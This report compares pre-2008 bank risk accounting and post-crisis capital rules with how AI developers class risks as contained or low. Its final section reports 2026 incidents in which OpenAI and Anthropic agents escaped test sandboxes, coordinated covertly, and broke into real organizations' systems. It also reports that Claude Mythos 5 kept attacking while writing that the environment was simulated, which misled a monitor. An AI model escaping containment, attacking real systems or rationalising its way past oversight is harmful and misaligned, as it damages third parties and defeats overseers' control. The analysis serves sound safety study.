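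This agrees with what investigators found at UBS and Citigroup, where keeping the top tranche helped to complete the deals. Banks that made these securities may also have held them because their staff felt able to judge them, or to reassure outside investors. The data cannot separate these motives.

Other explanations did worse in the study:

- **Capital rules.** Banks that increased their leverage most around the rule change that took effect in 2002 did not hold significantly more of the tranches in 2006. Banks allowed to use VaR to set capital for their trading books did not either, after adjusting for size. Conduits and SIVs were the exception, since they did add to the total.
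- **Expected rescues.** Holdings rose with size up to about $50 billion of assets. Beyond that, the share of assets in these tranches did not keep rising, as it might have if the largest banks were counting on a government rescue.
- **Chief executives' pay.** Neither bonuses, nor shareholdings, nor the link between pay and return on equity predicted the holdings.

None of this rules out bad pay incentives lower down. Traders decided what to buy, and banks do not publish what individual traders earn. The three largest banks owned half of all the tranches in the sample, and a study of 231 banks could easily miss a cause that operated at only three or four. The sample also leaves out investment banks such as Merrill Lynch.

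### Did stronger risk departments help?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure the authority of risk managers directly. They built an index for 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's, or if its board risk committee met often and had experienced members.

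Banks with a higher average index score in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, higher returns on their assets and better share performance. They also had lower tail risk, which the researchers define as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The link between the index and tail risk also appears when the researchers compare each bank with itself at different times between 1995 and 2010.

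A cautious bank may choose both safer assets and a stronger risk department, in which case the department did not cause the caution. The researchers' own evidence partly supports this. Banks with high tail risk in 1998, when Russia's default shook financial markets, had weaker risk departments in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. These banks seem to have kept their old habits rather than learned from the crisis. Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out the effect of habits that never change, and further tests suggest that shifting attitudes to risk do not explain the whole relationship between stronger risk departments and lower risk. The researchers still consider cause and effect very hard to separate.

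Studies using the index have produced conflicting results for mortgage securities. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with a high score in 2006 had less exposure to mortgage securities without government backing. Erel and colleagues used the same index for the 61 banks in their sample that had a score and found no significant relationship with holdings of highly rated tranches. They measured a different set of securities, and with so few banks they could have missed a moderate effect. Their result is therefore weak evidence that authority did not matter.

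I would not expect the index to detect what happened at Citigroup anyway.

It records titles, pay and meetings, and Citigroup had a chief risk officer with a staff and formal limits. But the OCC criticized the officer and staff for deferring to the business. Erel and colleagues add that a less independent risk manager can sometimes have more influence by working closely with traders and hearing about their plans early.

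### Expertise on a different desk

The people on Citigroup's mortgage trading desk understood subprime mortgages, and the desk escaped significant losses. But the OCC found that the bank let other desks build CDOs from subprime bonds and keep large parts of them, even though those desks lacked the expertise to manage them.

The departments that checked the CDO desks had similar gaps. The group that verified prices could compare a trader's valuation with a market quotation but had no established method for assets without one. When Citigroup introduced its new CDO model in 2007, the reviewer seemed unfamiliar with the details and did not assess how much the model's limitations might matter. Some people inside the bank favoured the harsher method, which valued the mortgage bonds first, but it was not the bank's official method.

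No single desk could have corrected this failure of measurement. The OCC found that holdings had not been totaled by underlying collateral. Such a total would have shown the CDO desks' holdings next to the mortgage desk's, and someone might have asked why the less experienced desks held so much more.

It is less certain that the mortgage specialists would have objected. UBS's research analysts doubted the quality of subprime loans but still trusted AAA securities, and the managers in Cheng and colleagues' study were buying second homes. Judging a super-senior tranche required knowing both that the BBB bonds were weak and how a CDO combined a hundred of them, and a mortgage trader could have known the first without the second.

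### What the more successful firms did

In its March 2008 review, the Senior Supervisors Group compared firms to find practices that went with smaller losses. The firms that fared better tended to use several measures of risk, so an error in VaR was less likely to go unnoticed. They shared information across the firm instead of leaving each business to judge its own positions. They also charged businesses for contingent funding, meaning money the firm might have to provide in an emergency.

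Citigroup valued its liquidity puts at 0.1 percentage points. An internal charge of 0.05 points a year for the cash that the bank might have to find would have offset half of that value. A charge of 0.1 points would have offset all of it, leaving the desk with only its arranging fees to set against the risk.

A charge also depends less than a limit does on a risk manager's willingness to refuse a powerful colleague, because the business pays it automatically and decides for itself whether the trade is still worthwhile. But somebody has to set the charge and defend it, which UBS did not do until 2007.

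The supervisors compared only eleven firms and already knew which had lost the most, so hindsight may partly explain which practices they singled out. A firm that had never entered the CDO business would have looked prudent whatever its risk reports contained. However, the Swiss regulator said its own investigation of UBS confirmed the supervisors' view of the causes.

### The hindsight objection

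Citigroup's former risk managers argued that before the crisis nobody would have taken a 30% fall in house prices seriously. The Swiss regulator wrote that no one could have foreseen the practical effects of the subprime crisis or its speed, though it still held UBS responsible for misjudging the risk. Cheng and colleagues also allow that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might not have recognized the bubble.

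The objection is fair to people who had to choose a stress scenario in 2005 using data that included no national fall in house prices. Even so, a 30% fall was less outlandish than it sounds. Prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, so a 30% fall would still have left them 40% above their 2000 level.

UBS could have reported $50 billion of super-senior tranches without taking a view on house prices, because a gross count records only how much a bank holds. A 1% fall in their price would have cost $500 million, or five years' income at the $100 million a year estimated earlier. A manager comparing that loss with the income could have asked whether the income was worth having, without first deciding whether a 1% fall was likely.

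Counting an exposure does not show how large is too large, and Citigroup's limit on its puts was too generous. But a bank can base a limit on what it could afford to lose. If Citigroup had capped each class of risky asset at a quarter of its $90.9 billion of regulatory capital, the limit would have been about $22.7 billion. That is less than the $25 billion of puts alone and little more than half of the super-senior total.

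Choosing a quarter instead of a half is still a judgement, but it doesn't require a forecast of house prices. Deciding which assets the ceiling should cover is harder. A bank would have to exempt government bonds, because it could hardly keep a liquidity reserve otherwise, and traders would then ask for exemptions for other safe assets. In 2006 AAA-rated tranches would have been among their first requests, and a risk manager would have needed both the evidence and the authority to refuse.

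## Did the rules made after 2008 bring these exposures into the count?

The rules made after 2008 mostly brought these exposures into the count, at least for calculating capital. A bank once needed about $1.25 million of capital to hold $1 billion of super-senior tranches in its trading book, according to an estimate given to the US crisis inquiry. Under the current international standard, it would need at least $80 million. But banks still set their own internal limits, and in two later failures a bank changed the model behind a limit it was exceeding.

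Most of the new rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators whose standards member countries write into their own law.

| Why the position counted for little | Main rule meant to correct this |
|---|---|
| It had an AAA rating | Higher capital for repackaged securitizations, and a leverage ratio that ignores ratings |
| The bank had hedged it | The same leverage ratio, which counts an asset in full even if the bank has hedged it |
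| An insurer had guaranteed it | A capital charge for the protection losing value as the insurer weakens |
| A separate vehicle owned it | Accounting rules that bring sponsored vehicles onto the balance sheet |
| The bank had only promised to fund it | A requirement to hold liquid assets against such promises |

### What UBS changed itself

In early 2008, before the regulators acted, UBS took its US mortgage securities, super-senior CDOs and related hedges out of VaR and the VaR limits because they had become too illiquid. According to UBS's *Second quarter 2008 report* (2008), the bank then controlled them mainly through volume limits, which it lowered as it sold the positions. It also added stress scenarios designed for them.

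*5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reported that taking the securities out of VaR cut the bank's ten-day figure from 665 million to 306 million Swiss francs. UBS still owned the securities, but anyone who followed VaR alone would have thought it had halved its risk. Taking them out made sense only because another limit covered them instead.

UBS also began to publish gross figures next to net ones. For one program, it reported a pool of assets with a notional amount of $16.9 billion, credit protection of $3.8 billion, and a net exposure of $13.0 billion. Under its earlier treatment of AMPS hedges, protection of that kind could have removed the whole pool from the reports. UBS counted CDOs as unhedged where it thought a monoline's protection had become ineffective.

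UBS's investment bank merged its market risk and credit risk departments, and a new board committee took responsibility for the largest concentrations of risk. UBS also planned to charge each division roughly what an independent competitor would pay to borrow, which would have ended the cheap funding that made super-senior tranches profitable.

UBS still kept some of the risk on assets it sold. In May 2008 a fund managed by BlackRock bought mortgage securities with a face value of about $22 billion from UBS for $15 billion. UBS lent the fund $11.25 billion, or 75% of the price. Merrill Lynch lent the same share to Lone Star's affiliate two months later. Outside investors in the BlackRock fund would bear the first $3.75 billion of losses, and UBS would bear the rest.

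### Higher charges for repackaged securities

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) gave securitizations in the trading book the same capital charges as in the banking book, so a bank could no longer lower its charge by choosing which book to hold them in. The Committee also ruled that bonds in a securitization warehouse did not belong in the trading book, since banks could not reliably sell or value them from day to day.

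Banks now had to hold more capital against a resecuritization, such as a CDO of mortgage bonds, than against an ordinary securitization with the same rating. Under the standard method, the charge was 3.2% for an AAA resecuritization and 1.6% for an ordinary AAA securitization. Under the internal ratings method, it was 1.6% for a senior AAA resecuritization and 0.56% for the safest ordinary tranches.

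The final rules let banks keep using their own models for some correlation trading, as *Correlation desks win relief from Basel trading book rules* reported. But the exemption excluded resecuritizations and home loans, so Citigroup's ABS correlation desk could not have used it for its subprime CDOs.

The same package introduced stressed VaR, which a bank calculates with data from a year of heavy losses and adds to its ordinary VaR. This can raise the measured risk many times over for a product that has already been through such a year. But super-senior tranches had not been through one by 2006, so stressed VaR would probably have shown as little risk then as Citigroup's historical stress tests did. It therefore protects a bank better against a repeat of an old crisis than against losses on a new product.

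The Committee relied on fixed charges for securitizations because it had not agreed that banks' methods adequately captured their credit risk. According to DerivSource, a Basel impact study found that the package as a whole would increase average capital requirements for trading books by two to three times their previous level, excluding correlation trading.

The Committee later decided to replace VaR in these rules with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Take the security with a 1-in-200 chance of losing half its value, which has a 99% VaR of zero. On $1 billion, its expected shortfall is

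(0.5% ÷ 2.5%) × $500 million = $100 million.

The new measure includes rare, large losses only if the analyst knows they are possible. An analyst who puts the chance of such a loss at zero will still get a result of zero.

### Insurers, vehicles and promises

The Committee's broader package, Basel III, followed in 2010. It requires banks to hold capital against the risk that a protection seller's credit weakens, even if the seller never defaults. ISDA estimated that banks had lost about $54 billion this way on monoline insurers.

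Basel III is less strict about wrong-way risk. Its strictest treatment applies when the seller of protection has a legal connection to the company whose debt it guarantees, such as a parent selling protection on its subsidiary. A monoline had no such connection to the CDOs it insured. Where there is no legal connection, banks have to look for wrong-way risk through stress tests, which depend on someone choosing a scenario in which the CDOs and the insurer fail together.

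Since 2010, American accounting rules have required a bank to consolidate a vehicle if it directs the vehicle's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains. A sponsor of a $1 billion conduit can no longer keep it off the balance sheet by selling the first $1 million of losses to an outsider. US regulators also stopped letting banks exclude consolidated conduits from risk-weighted assets.

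For promises of funding, Basel III introduced the liquidity coverage ratio. A bank must hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis, and must assume that its conduits cannot renew any paper falling due in that time. If half of the $25 billion of paper behind Citigroup's liquidity puts had fallen due within 30 days, the bank would have needed $12.5 billion of liquid assets. Suppose that holding them costs 0.2 percentage points a year (an invented figure). The cost is

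0.2% × $12.5 billion = $25 million,

which equals the value that Citigroup put on the whole program each year. CDOs do not count as liquid assets under this rule, and ordinary mortgage securities count only at a discount and up to a low ceiling, so UBS could not have filled the reserve with them.

### One billion dollars under two rules

The international leverage ratio requires a bank to hold core capital, mostly shareholders' equity, equal to at least 3% of its total exposure, whatever the ratings of its assets. A bank can't reduce that exposure by hedging or insuring an asset it owns.

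| Rule applied to $1 billion of super-senior CDO tranches | Capital required | Return on capital if the tranches earn $2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trading book before the crisis, at 800 to 1 | $1.25 million | 160% |
| 2009 rules, internal ratings method | $16 million | 12.5% |
| 2009 rules, standard method | $32 million | 6.3% |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | $30 million | 6.7% |
| Current international standard for resecuritizations, with a minimum risk weight of 100% | $80 million | 2.5% |

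A bank must satisfy both the risk-weighted rule and the leverage ratio. For this tranche, the risk-weighted rule is now stricter because regulators singled out resecuritizations after the losses. The leverage ratio is more useful for AAA assets that have not yet caused losses. A senior tranche of an ordinary securitization can have a risk weight of 15%, which requires $12 million of capital for each $1 billion, while the leverage ratio requires $30 million.

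Neither amount would have absorbed UBS's losses. Capital of 3% on $50 billion is $1.5 billion, but UBS wrote down $21.7 billion. The rules help mainly by discouraging banks from holding the position.

A 3% minimum leverage ratio would have restricted UBS tightly, judging by its accounts. In June 2007 the bank had total assets of 2,540 billion Swiss francs but risk-weighted assets of only 378 billion, or 15% of the total. Its core capital of about 46.5 billion francs looked strong at 12.3% of risk-weighted assets, but it was only 1.8% of total assets. To reach 3%, UBS would have had to raise nearly 30 billion francs more capital or shed roughly a trillion francs of assets. This estimate is rough because the leverage ratio measures derivatives differently from the accounts.

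Critics object that an unweighted limit pushes banks towards riskier assets. Government bonds and risky corporate loans count equally towards the leverage ratio, so a bank that is up against it can sell the bonds and buy higher-yielding loans without needing more capital for that ratio. The risk-weighted rule stops this eventually. With an 8% requirement, it becomes the stricter rule once a bank's average risk weight exceeds

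3% ÷ 8% = 37.5%.

UBS's average risk weight was 15%, so it could have more than doubled that average before the risk-weighted rule became the tighter limit. The objection is therefore a good one, though it is a stronger argument against replacing risk weights with a leverage ratio than against using both. US regulators accepted a version of it in 2025, when they relaxed their stricter leverage ratio for the largest banks, partly because the ratio discouraged those banks from dealing in government bonds.

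### Can banks now add up their exposures?

Capital rules work only if a bank can find all its positions. In January 2013 the Basel Committee published 11 principles for banks on collecting and reporting risk data, and gave the most important banks three years to comply. In *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, Kutler (2026) writes that "the job is still not done" ten years after that deadline.

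The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) covers 31 of the world's largest banks. *Focusing your BCBS 239 effort*, by Walker and Erlandsson, reports that only two banks complied fully with the principles, and the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2024) notes that the number had fallen since 2019. Average scores for completeness and for adaptability, the ability to answer new questions quickly, had barely changed. These two principles are the closest to what UBS lacked in 2007, when it could not total its subprime holdings across three units.

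A bank could fall short of full compliance, which is a demanding standard, and still know how many CDOs it owns. But the latest findings point to the same weakness. The Basel Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), based on meetings with supervisors and banks, reports that old computer systems still make it hard to trace figures to their origin, and that some banks struggle to produce accurate reports at short notice, particularly in a crisis. The newsletter suggests that banks practise producing these reports in calm periods.

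### JPMorgan changed its VaR model

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In 2012 it lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio of credit default swaps that the bank described as a hedge.

The office had exceeded its VaR limit in January of that year. At the end of the month it adopted a new model, which put its VaR for the first quarter at $67 million. After the losses emerged, JPMorgan recalculated the figure with the old model and got $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's opinion article *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012). The bank had not told investors about the model change when it first published the $67 million figure.

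JPMorgan's own inquiry later found an error in the new model's spreadsheet. A formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake halved the result and made prices look steadier than they were.

The 2009 rules introduced a separate calculation of possible losses over a year for correlation trading. A US Senate investigation found that early in 2012 this calculation showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion on the JPMorgan portfolio, very close to the eventual loss. The people responsible for the limit did not believe the result, and the investigation found that a risk manager in the office dismissed the numbers as "garbage".

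### Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, most of them government-backed. Almost none of these were likely to default, but their prices fell when interest rates rose.

The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank had repeatedly breached its limits on interest rate risk. Managers removed hedges that would have gained from rising rates, partly to protect income if rates fell. They also changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which lowered the measured risk without any change in the bonds.

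An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. A bank holds $100 billion of bonds, financed by $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. The bonds lose 6% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a two-point rise causes a $12 billion loss. Depositors who accept low interest are now worth more to the bank, and each year they stay offsets $1.8 billion of that loss, or 2% of deposits.

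| Average time depositors stay | Loss on bonds | Offsetting gain on deposits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $12 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 years | $12 billion | $3.6 billion | $8.4 billion |
| They leave at once | $12 billion | $0 | $12 billion |

The bank cuts the measured loss by almost two-thirds when it assumes that depositors will stay for five years instead of two. If they leave at once, the loss exceeds the bank's equity.

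The post-2008 rules did not correct for the interest rate risk in Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. The leverage ratio included the bonds, but most were counted at a recorded value that did not reflect their fall in price, because the bank had classified them as investments it would hold to maturity. International rules let each supervisor decide what capital to require for this kind of risk. American regulators had also exempted banks like this one from the liquidity coverage ratio in 2019.

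### Risk that one bank sells and another finances

Banks again use structures that reduce the capital they need for assets they keep. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a pool of loans and pays investors to cover part of the losses. The Basel Committee's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026) gives an example with €2 billion of loans at a risk weight of 55%, which need €88 million of capital.

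The bank keeps the first 1% of losses and investors cover the next 8%, or €160 million. The bank then needs capital for the full €20 million of first losses, and for the safest 91% of the pool at a weight of 15%:

€20 million + (€1,820 million × 15% × 8%) = €41.8 million.

The transfer more than halves the requirement. But it doesn't change the leverage ratio, because the loans stay on the balance sheet, as Babu, Chui and Stephanou (2026) point out in *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers*. At a 3% leverage ratio, the bank needs €60 million for these loans with or without the transfer.

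These deals are safer than the pre-crisis ones in several ways. Investors usually hand over the full €160 million in advance, so the bank does not depend on their ability to pay later, whereas UBS depended on the monolines' ability to pay. Most pools contain whole corporate loans rather than thin slices of other deals, and the Committee found no cases of banks repackaging the transfers.

Some investors, however, borrow this money from other banks. Suppose an investor borrows €80 million of the €160 million from a second bank and pledges its claim on the €160 million as security. If the loans lose 7%, or €140 million, the first bank bears €20 million and the investor's claim loses €120 million, leaving only €40 million to secure the €80 million loan. If the investor fails, the second bank loses €40 million, and the two banks together bear €60 million of the €140 million loss.

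The second bank can demand more collateral as the claim loses value, but by then the investor may have none left to post. Such loans typically last three to twelve months, while the transfers last for years, so an investor could also lose its funding during a downturn.

Nobody knows exactly how common this is. British supervisors linked bank financing to about 10% of the global market, and warned in April 2025 that some banks had counted the collateral imprudently. Babu and colleagues put investors' total borrowing at about €10 billion, using several rough assumptions. They consider the risks modest at present, since the transfers protect 2% or less of bank loans in the main markets. But at some European banks, the transfers cover over a third of corporate lending. In December 2025 the Committee was working on fuller disclosure, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Banking Watchdog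 Mulls Tighter SRT Disclosure Guidelines* (2025).

### Lending to private credit funds

Private credit is lending by funds and other non-banks that negotiate directly with the borrower. It totals between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion worldwide. Banks lend to these funds, and sometimes to the companies that the funds finance, so if one company fails, a bank can lose money on both its loan to the company and its loan to the fund.

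The Financial Stability Board (2026) warned in May that the private credit market has complex links with banks and opaque valuations, and has not been through a long downturn. According to American Banker's summary of the report, *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system*, some banks have trouble adding up their exposures to this market and stress-testing them. *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was visiting large banks, including JPMorgan, to ask about their total exposure, the quality of the collateral and how they value the loans.

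The industry is less worried. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote to shareholders that private credit "probably does not present a systemic risk", according to mallowstreet's *FSB warns of 'difficult to detect' risks in private credit*. Earlier, after the American companies Tricolor and First Brands collapsed in 2025, he had warned that more bad loans would come to light. Both statements can be true, because a market can produce large losses at particular banks without endangering the whole system. But his claim about systemic risk depends on the total exposure and how it is spread, which supervisors cannot yet measure consistently, as The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across $2T private credit market* notes.

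American regulators have proposed lower minimum risk weights for some securitizations and corporate loans. Experts quoted in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) expect this to make private credit assets more attractive to banks. Banks must now hold $16 million of capital for each $1 billion of a senior securitization tranche at the American minimum weight of 20%, compared with $80 million for ordinary corporate loans at a 100% weight. If the minimum fell to the international 15%, they would have to hold $12 million for the tranche.

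## Which AI risks are now recorded as contained, mitigated or absent?

Like banks before 2008, AI developers class some risks as contained, mitigated or absent, though they have no equivalent of a balance sheet for risk. In 2026 several of these classifications turned out to be wrong or doubtful. The best evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of it comes from the companies' own investigations, and some from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

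Most of the incidents involved agents, which are AI models that work through a task by themselves, often by writing and running programs. Developers set agents difficult tasks, called evaluations, to find out what a new model can do. Each attempt at a task is called a run.

| How the developer classes the risk | Closest bank counterpart | What the classification can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs are isolated | Assets in an off-balance-sheet vehicle | A connection that still exists |
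| Risk is low after safeguards | Net exposure after a hedge | Runs without the safeguards |
| The model is below a danger threshold | An AAA rating | Measurement error near the threshold |
| The model is unreleased, so release checks don't apply | Liquidity puts missing from the supervisor's risk systems | Use inside the company or by its partners |

### Test runs classed as isolated

OpenAI runs many evaluations in sandboxes, virtual computers that restrict what an agent can affect. Most agents should be unable to contact one another, and for some tasks OpenAI also turns off internet access. In July 2026 both barriers failed during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents reached the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

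METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. Some refused to join the attack, but others shared discoveries and divided up the work. Anyone counting sandboxes would have treated them as 1,200 separate tests, much as the rating agencies treated a CDO full of similar BBB slices as diversified.

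OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the first signs of failure came two months before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. One agent left a message for others on 12 May, and another gained internet access on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed the evaluations, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery of the break-in, eight days after it began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

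OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, knew the connection was open. The earliest of the six runs dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

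Anthropic explained in a later assessment that its first count was too low because its automated search had missed a set of runs with internet access. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of what its models had written and done and found no other case as severe, so the total was four incidents in seven runs. UBS could not total its subprime positions when its losses began, whereas Anthropic could search its records within months, although it did so only after another company's accident.

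All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain and cites the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". If several developers rely on one testing company, a single mistake by that company can break test isolation for all of them. Buyers of bond insurance had a similar problem when their insurers had all guaranteed the same kind of CDO.

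In Anthropic's case, "isolated" described the intended set-up, and nobody had checked every possible route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic says such a check, or live monitoring of the runs, could have revealed the mistake sooner. OpenAI's case is more worrying because the company had checked its sandbox and the agents still found a way out.

### Risk after safeguards

A released model normally comes with safeguards, including standing instructions, classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests or actions) and systems that monitor what the model does. A developer that calls a model's risk low usually means the net risk, which is what remains with these safeguards in place.

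The July incidents happened with many safeguards switched off, because both companies were trying to measure what the underlying model could do and safeguards would have hidden part of that. Anthropic says that testing in this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Isolation was therefore the justification for doing without the other protections, and when it failed, little besides the models' own training was left to protect real systems from the agents.

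OpenAI later estimated how much difference the safeguards would have made by building a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while attempting the ExploitGym evaluation. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

A reduction of that size helps only where the safeguards are running. Suppose, with invented figures, an agent with safeguards causes a serious failure in 1 run in 100,000 and an agent without them in 1 run in 1,000. The table shows the expected number of serious failures in a million runs.

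| Share of runs without safeguards | Failures in protected runs | Failures in unprotected runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 10 | 19.9 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 50 | 59.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Leaving 1% of runs unprotected doubles the expected number of failures. If 5% are unprotected, those runs cause 84% of the expected failures. A developer that reported only the failure rate for protected runs would make much the same error as UBS, which left whole positions out of its reports because AMPS trades covered the first few per cent of losses.

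Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its most advanced training runs and a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the break-in happened. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It now requires such monitoring for every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

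Anthropic also tested its safeguards against the incidents after the fact. One set of cyber classifiers would have blocked all three cases that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers built into its coding product would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but the companies already knew what they were looking for. Stressed VaR has the same limitation because it is calibrated to a past period of financial stress.

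Unlike UBS, however, the developers tried to measure the gross risk by testing models with safeguards off. They published embarrassing results, and Anthropic also released the full transcript of its most serious case so that others could study it.

Measuring gross risk is harder for a developer than for a bank. A bank can add up the face value of $50 billion of CDOs without making them more dangerous, but someone has to run an unprotected agent to find out what it can do. All of the break-ins described here happened during such measurements. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported an incident during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to assess that incident separately.

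### When the protection fails with the thing it protects against

Bond insurers were weakest when their customers most needed them, an example of wrong-way risk. Monitoring AI models may carry a similar risk. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, often another AI model, reads this text for signs of trouble. This works less well if whatever leads a model to do harm also makes its reasoning look innocent.

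Something similar happened with Claude Mythos 5. During a test in which it was supposed to attack only a fictional company, it published a malicious software package on the open internet, and 15 real systems installed it. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic later tested a new type of monitor on this transcript, the monitor accepted that explanation and raised no alarm. It caught the other two cases, but the one it missed was the one that concerned Anthropic most.

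People were misled too. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models had been trying to do the right thing on false information. It based this largely on what the models had written. Anthropic withdrew the claim in a later assessment, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript with clearer signs that its targets were real. The model usually continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had been interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing.

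This one case doesn't show that monitoring gets worse with every new model. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning of this kind has generally become less common in Anthropic's released models. The company's live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, also reliably caught the behavior. But Anthropic is cautious about the lower rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the test was simulated, which was true this time. It also says its monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

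A developer could account for the problem by checking how well a monitor performs on the worst cases, instead of relying on an average detection rate. Similarly, the banks would have needed to know how likely their insurers were to pay in a year when CDOs had collapsed.

### Models classed below a danger threshold

Anthropic has set thresholds at which it intends to have stronger protections in place. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, one threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough for it to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

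A threshold like this works somewhat like a credit rating, because the class a model falls into helps decide how much protection it needs. UBS's internal ratings of its bond insurers are a closer parallel than agency ratings, because the agencies were separate companies, while Anthropic chose this threshold, estimates its own position and decides what to publish.

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

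A bank desk at 98.5% of its limit is within the limit because its position is known, whereas a research speed-up is a rough estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty above 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40%. The benchmark trend is not exactly what the threshold measures, and it includes models trained after the August report. Still, the margin of error is too wide to show whether the company was above or below the threshold.

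In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its report on the situation in October. The blogger Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that it "looks like" Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

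A model can be in the wrong class without being very dangerous yet. But the mistake delays the stronger protections, and the delay is more harmful if the models are improving twice as fast as before.

Classification also gets harder when models approach the maximum score on the tests. If one model scores 98 on a test of 100 tasks, a far better model can gain only two more points, so the scores barely reflect the improvement. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, says that this had happened to the company's best task-based tests for automated research, and that Anthropic kept its "low" rating with noticeably less conviction. Citigroup had a similar problem when it kept its CDO tranches at par, because the fixed valuation gave it no warning.

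Developers then have to rely more on softer evidence. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is far above the estimated speed-up of the research as a whole. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, or the time they save on one task may leave them waiting for something else.

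The ratings are hard to use because they are words. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that it had earlier missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. All these changes might be justified, but a reader can't tell whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times the risk.

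### Uses outside release checks

Many safety checks happen shortly before a model's public release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even the strictest pre-release check would not have covered it.

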